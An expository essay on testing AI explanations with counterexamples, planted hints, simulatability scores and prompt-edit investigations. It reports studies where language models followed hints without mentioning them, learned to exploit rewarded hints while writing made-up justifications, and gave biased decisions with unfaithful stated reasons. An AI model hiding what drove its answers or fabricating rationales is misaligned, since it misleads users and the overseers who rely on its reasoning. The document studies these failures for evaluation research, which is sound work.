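# Testing an AI system's explanations and metrics with counterexamples, causal interventions and untouched holdouts

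## What an explanation claims and how it can be tested

An explanation of an AI system is a claim about why the system produced a particular output, such as why it rejected a loan application. People want these explanations because nobody wrote the rules that the system follows. A modern AI model is usually a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers (its weights) are learned from data. Engineers can read every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an answer.

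Many of the best-studied cases involve language models. A user gives the model a prompt, which is the text it responds to. The model turns the prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers at a given layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

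### Where explanations come from

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. The reply is called a self-explanation. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought, and readers commonly take this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the company asked its model Claude how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95. Its reply described the school method of carrying the 1.

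The same researchers had traced the computation inside the model and found a different method. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. This is a different kind of explanation, a researcher's account of the mechanism. The components that carry out the behaviour are called a circuit, and the field that looks for circuits is called mechanistic interpretability.

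Explanations also come from tools that translate activations into a form people can understand. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a few active features, which researchers or other models then label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that produces prose directly. One copy of Claude writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two copies are trained to make the rebuilt activation resemble the original, and the tool is scored on that resemblance. The descriptions are sometimes wrong. For example, one included phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" that were not in the text. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, and Anthropic tries to corroborate these readings with independent methods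 before fully trusting them.

In the addition example, the model's explanation contradicts the researchers' account. The researchers examined the model's internals, but their account is also a claim that needs testing. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Researchers dispute whether a model has any special knowledge of its own workings, but its explanations need testing whether or not it does.

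### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. The explanation "I carried the 1" is highly plausible but, if the researchers' account is right, unfaithful.

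Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement can measure only an explanation's plausibility, because a person who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not show that it matches the model's reasoning either. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides.

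In lending, the distinction has legal weight. US lenders who refuse credit must give their principal reasons. Under the official interpretation published by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that developers have proposed explanation algorithms for generating these notices, so how to check the algorithms' explanations is a practical question.

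### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone in postcode A, approves everyone in postcode B and never uses income. It refuses an applicant from postcode A who earns £24,000, and the stated reason is low income. That explanation is false, but it is plausible because lenders do turn people down for low income. It also fits this applicant and nearly every past decision, because in the bank's records nearly everyone in A earns little and nearly everyone in B earns well. More records of the same sort would therefore not show that the explanation is false.

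We can expose a wrong explanation by testing its predictions about cases that the records lack. If low income caused the refusal, raising the income to £60,000 and leaving the rest of the application unchanged should produce an approval. Changing only the postcode should make no difference.

| Income | Postcode | Decision if income is the reason | Decision the model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| £24,000 | A | refuse | refuse |
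| £60,000 | B | approve | approve |
| £60,000 | A | approve | refuse |
| £24,000 | B | refuse | approve |

The bank's records consist almost entirely of cases like the first two rows, where the true and the false explanation agree.

Submitting the £60,000 application from postcode A is a counterfactual test because it changes one thing and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The resulting refusal is a counterexample, a case in which the prediction fails. An intervention is any deliberate change made to measure its effect. It can also be made inside the network, for instance by overwriting the activations that carry the postcode with those computed for a different address. A null control repeats the analysis where the supposed structure no longer exists. If an explanation tool names income even for a copy of the model with random weights, its answer is not evidence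 about the trained model. A holdout is a set of applications that the researcher sets aside and does not consult until the explanation is final.

Null controls are needed because several families of explanation method can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The paper takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the day, they found brain regions predictive of social emotions.

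A failed prediction does not always refute an explanation. "Income was too low" does not specify how much would have been enough, so a refusal at £26,000 would not refute it. An applicant may also have had both too little income and too much existing debt, and raising the income alone would then not change the decision, even though income counted. The more exactly an explanation states what would have changed the decision, the more clearly a test can confirm or refute it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed giving people explanations in this form, uses the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. Running the model once with the income set to £45,000 checks that statement.

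Real models show a milder version of the invented failure. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of loan applications that differed in a single attribute. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It never cited religion in its written reasoning. Instead, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the application it refused, and the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness in the one it approved. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

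With an average shift that small, finances could still determine most decisions, so the stated reasons may be more often incomplete than invented. The test inputs are also uncertain because a language model wrote the variations, and some may have changed more than the intended attribute, even though a quality check removed 42% of the candidate attributes.

### Why a metric is also a hypothesis

The bank might want to score its explanation, and an obvious score is the share of past decisions that the explanation reproduces. On the records described above, a false explanation would score near 100%. The calculation would be correct, but the bank would be wrong to assume that a higher score means a more faithful explanation. Every metric depends on an assumption like this, so the metric is itself a hypothesis that evidence can count against.

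Psychologists encountered the problem with quantities such as personality, which no instrument measures directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applied the idea to benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare language models. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

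*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Scores on two tests of mathematical skill should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a test of history trivia (discriminant validity). If all the scores move together, there is little reason to think that the mathematics tests measure mathematics specifically. Similarly, two faithfulness scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with, for example, the length of the explanation.

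Faithfulness scores have a poor record so far. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three established scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven scores on models whose reasons they had arranged in advance. In one example, they describe a model altered to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another altered to treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, and a working score should rate the Berlin explanation above the London one for the first model. All seven scores often failed to beat chance.

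*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Researchers often score properties such as an explanation's stability as good in themselves. The paper recommends treating the usefulness of such a property as a hypothesis to be tested for a given task.

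### The demand for falsifiable claims

The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim were among those who called for more rigour in interpretability research, in a 2017 paper. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) built on those calls in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Their first demand was that researchers state and test hypotheses that could turn out false, a standard they took from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence must be able to refute a statement about reality. They complained that researchers relied on intuition and striking pictures, such as saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A map that highlights a cat's ears feels like an explanation whether or not the network used the ears. Explanations based on single neurons had a similar appeal. One well-known study found a neuron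 that responded to the sentiment of a text, but when other researchers ablated it (removed its contribution), the network could still label sentiment about as well as before.

Leavitt and Morcos also showed how to make a vague claim more testable in stages, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. The claim that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function cannot be tested, because nobody can say what it rules out. It is possible to test whether such neurons exist, but they might exist without affecting the network's function. A better version predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating curve neurons lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative explanation, that the network spreads the feature over many neurons, in which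 case removing the spread-out pattern should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three further requirements for a claim. It should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across repeated runs and when the inputs shift. It should also be predictive, stating what the model will do under untested conditions. Their main example has the same structure as the loan case. A translation model renders "the doctor" as masculine in Spanish, and one neuron is active whenever it does so. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading implies a biased model, and telling the two apart requires testing the model on sentences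 that break this pattern.

They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three demands. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Attention maps, which show how heavily a network weights each part of the input, fail all three. Probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a property in the activations, does comparatively well, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two.

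*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures the reproducibility of claims based on circuits. The analyst lists every choice of method that a competent colleague could defend, runs the analysis under all combinations, and reports the share of analyses that reach the most common conclusion. The claim passes only if that share reaches a threshold such as 95%. This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide which method is correct. The paper tested it on one model and one task, so how larger models would fare is unknown.

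*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of the field and distinguishes explanations that match only a model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. Carrying the 1 gives the right answer for every sum, including 95 for 36 + 59, so as long as the model adds correctly, no test on outputs alone can distinguish that explanation from the two-path account. Telling them apart requires examining the model's internal steps or changing them. Anthropic changed them in a test that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should if the model works out the state first.

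Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research has no signal as clear as predictive accuracy, which showed deep learning researchers which methods worked. They are responding to researchers who would rather keep building methods and let the standards follow, as happened in deep learning, where working systems came long before theory. Their argument seems right, and the results on faithfulness scores support it.

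Strict falsification also has a problem, because an explanation short enough to be useful leaves things out. It will therefore fail to match the model's behaviour on some inputs, and a determined critic can usually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg thought these repeated refutations were unproductive and called for judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness on particular tasks or regions of input. The loan explanation could take that form: for salaried applicants who ask for less than £10,000, raising the income above £40,000 reverses a refusal in at least 95% of cases, and changing the postcode reverses it in at most 2%. This claim allows for occasional exceptions, but a few hundred test runs could still refute it.

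## Changing the input to test an explanation's predictions

A second application was enough to expose the false reason for the refused loan. Researchers test language models in much the same way, using two main methods. They can add something to the prompt that influences the model's answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. They can also show the explanation to an observer and check whether the observer gets better at predicting the model's answers to altered prompts.

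### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-cause method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. These features shifted the models' answers, but the chain of thought never mentioned them.

In 2025 Anthropic used the method on two reasoning models, which are models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. One was its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The experiment has four steps:

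1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint added, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint in those cases.

This is a counterfactual test, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including one stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

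Anthropic then trained models in a setting that rewarded them for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Instead, the chain of thought often made up a case for the wrong answer. This is worse than leaving out a detail, because it gives the reader a reason that did not produce the answer.

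Anthropic noted that these quiz questions were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing. A model may have to write down what it relies on in order to solve a harder task, so the rates could be higher there.

### Following a hint and mentioning it

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint that pointed to wrong answers. Young measured two rates that are easy to confuse. The influence rate is the share of all hinted runs in which the answer moved to the hinted option. The acknowledgment rate is the share of those influenced runs in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

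How often a hint influences an answer without being mentioned depends on both how often hints change the answer and how often the model acknowledges their influence. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B had similar acknowledgment rates, 73.1% and 68.3%, but hints changed MiniMax's answer in 20.2% of runs and Qwen's in 44.6%. Multiplying each influence rate by the share of unacknowledged cases gives roughly 5 unmentioned influences per 100 hinted questions for MiniMax and 14 for Qwen.

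A model can also make the opposite mistake and blame a hint that made no difference. The standard test misses this because it looks only at influenced cases, so a model that blamed the hint every time would score 100%. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a score that penalises both mistakes. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and decides whether the hint changed the answer. Recall is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly clears. The score is the geometric mean of the two:

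score = √(recall × specificity)

A model that always blames the hint gets a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its score is 0.

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change in answer after a hint is added may not be due to the hint. Young ran each prompt once, with the models set to choose their most probable output, which reduces this variation but may not remove it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers with the hint and ten without. They counted the hint as influential only if it raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 50 percentage points.

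The acknowledgment rate depends heavily on how the researcher detects a mention. Young compared two methods on the same 10,276 influenced cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. The other was a pipeline that searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of three other models. The judge put the overall rate at 69.7% and the pipeline put it at 82.6%. The results for each kind of hint differ more:

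| What the hint tells the model about the answer | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrase-search pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

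The professor hint has the second-lowest acknowledgment rate under the judge and the highest under the pipeline. A likely reason is that a chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion without relying on it, and a phrase search counts the mention either way. Young (2026) uses such differences to argue in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that an acknowledgment rate is not an objective property of a model.

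Anthropic reported that R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young, using Claude as the judge, reported 74.8%. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. Across the 12 models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. I would not compare these rates with those from another study unless the hints and the judge were the same.

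Readers are also less likely to learn about the hint if they see only a model's final answer and not its reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### What a missing mention shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests wrongly label incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so a readable account has to leave most of them out. They found that other metrics rated as faithful many of the chains of thought that a hint test had flagged as unfaithful, including more than half in some models. This is weak support for their view because such metrics did poorly in their own earlier study.

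The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how the omissions could arise. Training might teach models to leave some information out. But models may also omit the hint simply because mentioning it doesn't help produce the answer, as the sentences in a chain of thought usually do. On this account, the hint often nudges the reasoning towards one option as it develops, rather than the model making up the reasoning after reaching an answer.

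This could well be right about many chains of thought, and it is a good reason not to describe every model that doesn't mention the hint as lying. But the hint test keeps only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer. Whether we call an explanation that omits the hint unfaithful or incomplete, it will lead readers to wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

### How far hint results reach

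Hint tests work only if hints change the model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that susceptibility to hints is a weakness that better models will inevitably lose, leaving the tests with too few cases to measure. They call this the vanishing signal problem. The concern is reasonable in the long run, but the answers of Young's 12 models still changed in 20% to 45% of hinted runs. Several of those were flagship models at the time of testing.

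I am more concerned about whether we can infer anything about other explanations from good results on hints. Hase and Potts trained models to write chains of thought from which another model could predict what the answer would have been without the hint. On a set of logic problems, the monitor's recall of cases influenced by the hint rose from 12% to 87%, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the uninfluenced cases.

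One example concerns a person who ate the last donut after their husband had said he was saving it. The user adds that they think this was not morally unacceptable. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed and wrote that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see this in what it wrote. It said that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and that its answer was therefore "no".

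The improvement was mostly limited to hints like those in training, which all favoured an option. When Hase and Potts used hints against an option, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for the usual hints. They also trained models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, but this raised the score by only about 2 points, compared with 35 for hints. Neither type of training carried over to the other type of change.

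A model could therefore do very well on hint tests and still explain most of its behaviour badly. Training on more varied material seems to generalise better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to many kinds of prompts would change their behaviour. The models also got better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, although the training did not target hints.

### Scoring an explanation by the predictions it allows

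A broader test measures simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

Many predictions are easy without an explanation, so the observer's accuracy alone does not show how much the explanation helped. For example, similar loan applications usually get the same decision, so an observer can do well by repeating the first answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore have the observer predict each case twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain is A₁ − A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is the accuracy with it.

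This gain is hard to compare between tasks. An observer who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, however good the explanation is. The most that anyone can gain is 1 − A₀, the share of predictions that were wrong to begin with. Dividing by it gives the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it. The gain is 0.09, the room for improvement is 0.30, and the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Out of 1,000 predictions, the number of errors falls from 300 to 210, a drop of 30%. This is a net figure, so the explanation might have corrected 120 errors and caused 30 new ones.

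An NSG of 1 means the explanation removed every error, 0 means it gave no net help, and a negative score means it made predictions worse. The score becomes unstable when the task is easy. If the observer starts at 98% accuracy, a change of one percentage point moves the NSG by 0.5.

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee is about to leave. For the altered question, they used another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This avoids implausible cases, such as a medically inconsistent patient, that editing one feature at a time can create. Five other language models acted as observers for 7,000 pairs of questions.

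The explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). These figures are averages, and NSG varied widely between subjects, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations gave no detectable help or made predictions worse.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. The reported rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model. In the income questions, these failures were more common when the altered record had a different education level or occupation. Changes of race, sex or age made little difference. The researchers think the explanations misled mostly because the models described poorly how they weighed the relevant facts, not because the explanations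 left out a social bias.

Even a perfect explanation would not bring the NSG to 100%, because some models answer the same question differently on different runs. For two models, the researchers calculated the score of an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

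A positive NSG is evidence that an explanation is useful, but weaker evidence that it is faithful. Explanations by other models that gave the same answer helped nearly as much, so most of the gain seems to come from information an outsider could also supply. An explanation can predict every answer and still describe the wrong mechanism, as "I carried the 1" does for addition.

### Who predicts, and on which questions

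The score also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both people and language models as observers. The observers saw a model's answer to a yes/no question, with and without its explanation, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question.

When the 28 people in the study saw explanations by OpenAI's GPT-4, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, and a difference of that size on 700 follow-up questions could well be due to chance. We would expect a large gain in confidence with little gain in accuracy from explanations that are more plausible than faithful.

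The written comments that Hong and Roth collected help explain this. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up, and badly when it offered a persuasive detail that did not settle the new question. After noticing that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The guess was reasonable but wrong, and the participant had predicted correctly before reading the explanation.

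Explanations helped language models much more, raising the weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger judge had less room to improve because it could already predict more without help. The judges first decided whether they had enough information to predict, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. The AI judge's predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, when a coin toss would match 50% of the time. Tests with AI judges are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will help people.

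The results also depend on the choice of follow-up questions. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the follow-up added background facts to the original question, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up. The most revealing type of question differed between the AI judges. Explanations could add little for the stronger judge on questions with added background facts, because it could already answer many of them. Mayne and colleagues found that their conclusion held when they changed the observer and how far the altered question was from the original, but they tested only yes/no questions, mostly about structured records. Any report of an NSG therefore needs to describe the observers and questions used to measure it.

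### Testing explanations of behaviour nobody planned

Most people use language models for open-ended work, where nobody knows in advance which part of the prompt matters. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find odd behaviour in this sort of material and test explanations of it. The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It answers each prompt 30 times.
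2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes/no question for deciding whether a given answer shows that behaviour, and the question stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt to test a possible cause, collects 30 new answers and measures how far the rate of the behaviour has moved. It runs between 5 and 15 of these experiments.
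4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. The researchers keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10 for their evaluation.

In the paper's main example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded result is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 answers contained this kind of mistake.

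The investigator renamed the parameters max and min to a and b, leaving the rest of the code unchanged. The mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The original names seem to have led Gemma to treat max as the largest number the function could return.

Further edits tested this explanation and some alternatives. Showing the function without the rest of the script left the error rate at about 93%, so the surrounding code did not cause the errors. Calling the parameters "upper" and "lower" produced the error 57% of the time, as expected if names that suggest limits cause it. Replacing either name alone removed most of the errors, so the pair matters more than either word. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters do reduced the error rate only to 73%, though I would have expected it to work much better.

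Karvonen and colleagues still treat the investigator's explanations as hypotheses, and they score other methods using only the measured results of the edits. From each investigation they take up to two true and two false claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it moved it by 15 or less. They discard claims about edits with effects in between. Renaming the parameters moved the error rate by 83 points, so the claim that this edit would change the rate by at least 30 points counts as true.

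The wide gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that chance will produce a wrong label. With only 30 answers, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 9 points, so if the measured change is 30 points, the true change could be 15 or 45. The false claims are also hard to dismiss at a glance, because each comes from an idea the investigator thought worth testing.

### Do tools that read activations help?

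The researchers used these claims to test three tools that had helped in earlier audits: sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. A predictor model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It had no tools in the baseline condition. In each of the other conditions, it could use one of the tools up to five times.

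The scores below are AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
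| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also allowed more tool calls, changed how much of the activations the predictor could inspect, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better prompts and settings, but none of this produced a gain.

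The tools' output often changed the predictors' answers, but it usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour without connecting them. Among 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the connection in three. This output also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on the false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

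In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. When Opus had only the transcript, it leaned towards the right answer, that changing the default would affect the lookup. The autoencoder's descriptions contained many references to famous streamers, and xqc is one. After seeing these descriptions, Opus wrongly concluded that the change would make no difference.

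The test covered only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change them, because a predictor could use such a tool to approximate the experiment whose result it had to predict. The missing connection may still be present in the activations in a form these tools do not reveal, or finding it may require access to the weights.

Self-explanations did no better on this material. Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model explained their own behaviour, but their explanations did not help five observer models. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on explanations from CHIVE, the new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

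The two studies sampled very different behaviour, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the positive results of Mayne and colleagues. Mayne and colleagues averaged over ordinary yes/no decisions about a short list of features, where a sensible reason is often the right one. CHIVE selects behaviour that surprised a capable model, where the obvious reason is likely to be wrong. Self-explanations can be useful on average and still fail when a model behaves strangely, which is when people are most likely to ask for them.

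An investigator tested an explanation from Qwen3-8B without planting a hint. A user had given the model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Cases like this also ease the worry that the signal will vanish as models learn to ignore planted hints, because researchers can look for mistakes that models still make.

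### If anyone can run the experiment

An obvious objection to all of these tests is that anyone who can rename the parameters and run Gemma again doesn't need an explanation to predict what will happen. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and say that doing well on their test is not useful in itself. They defend it as practice for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt. AI companies already use interpretability tools on such questions, for instance to investigate whether a model suspected that it was being tested but did not say so. If a tool can't find causes when we can check the answer, we have little reason to trust it when we can't. This argument depends on how closely the two kinds of question resemble each other, which nobody has measured.

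Once someone has noticed and described an oddity, a good model can often suggest plausible causes without any special tool. This weakens the argument that an explanation is useful because it suggests which of the countless possible edits to test. The researchers looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. It is harder to find out which suggested cause is right, and the experiment is what tests this.

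Explanations matter more to people who cannot run the model. The refused applicant cannot submit a thousand altered applications, and may spend a year trying to earn more because of the bank's letter. The bank can test the stated reason in seconds, and a regulator could require it to do so for a sample of its letters.

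## Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

The refused applicant would have less need of a test if the bank's model could reliably report why it had refused. People often assume that it can, because we seem to know our own thoughts in a way nobody else does. Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers ask models about very different things.

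### Why a self-explanation is a hypothesis

Suppose the bank uses a language model, and a clerk asks it afterwards why it refused the application. The argument for treating its reply as a hypothesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model produces the reply in a separate computation, after it has made the decision.
2. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever drove the decision.
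3. Training can reward replies that sound convincing, whether or not they are accurate.
4. The reply could therefore be plausible and wrong, so we need outside evidence before relying on it.

A language model computes its explanation separately from its decision, because each word of the explanation comes from a new pass through the network. Within the same conversation, those passes can still draw on the activations for the earlier text, including those that led to the decision. The relevant information may therefore be available to the model, even if it doesn't use it.

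This premise fits a chain of thought less well. The model writes the chain first and then computes its answer partly from that text, so the text can be one of the answer's causes. But the hint tests showed that the text can still leave out what influenced the answer.

There is good evidence that a model's report can ignore what drove its answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how its answers to multiple-choice questions would change if they removed a hint. About half of the answers did change, but the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues asked the same model a similar question in a different format, and it said its answer would change at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. A report that is the same in both cases carries no information about the cause.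 Nobody had trained the model for this task, though, and training helps a great deal.

There is less evidence that training rewards plausibility. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings, and a rater can see whether an explanation is convincing but not how the network reached its decision. Such training might encourage explanations like one that Mayne and colleagues obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave the model a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

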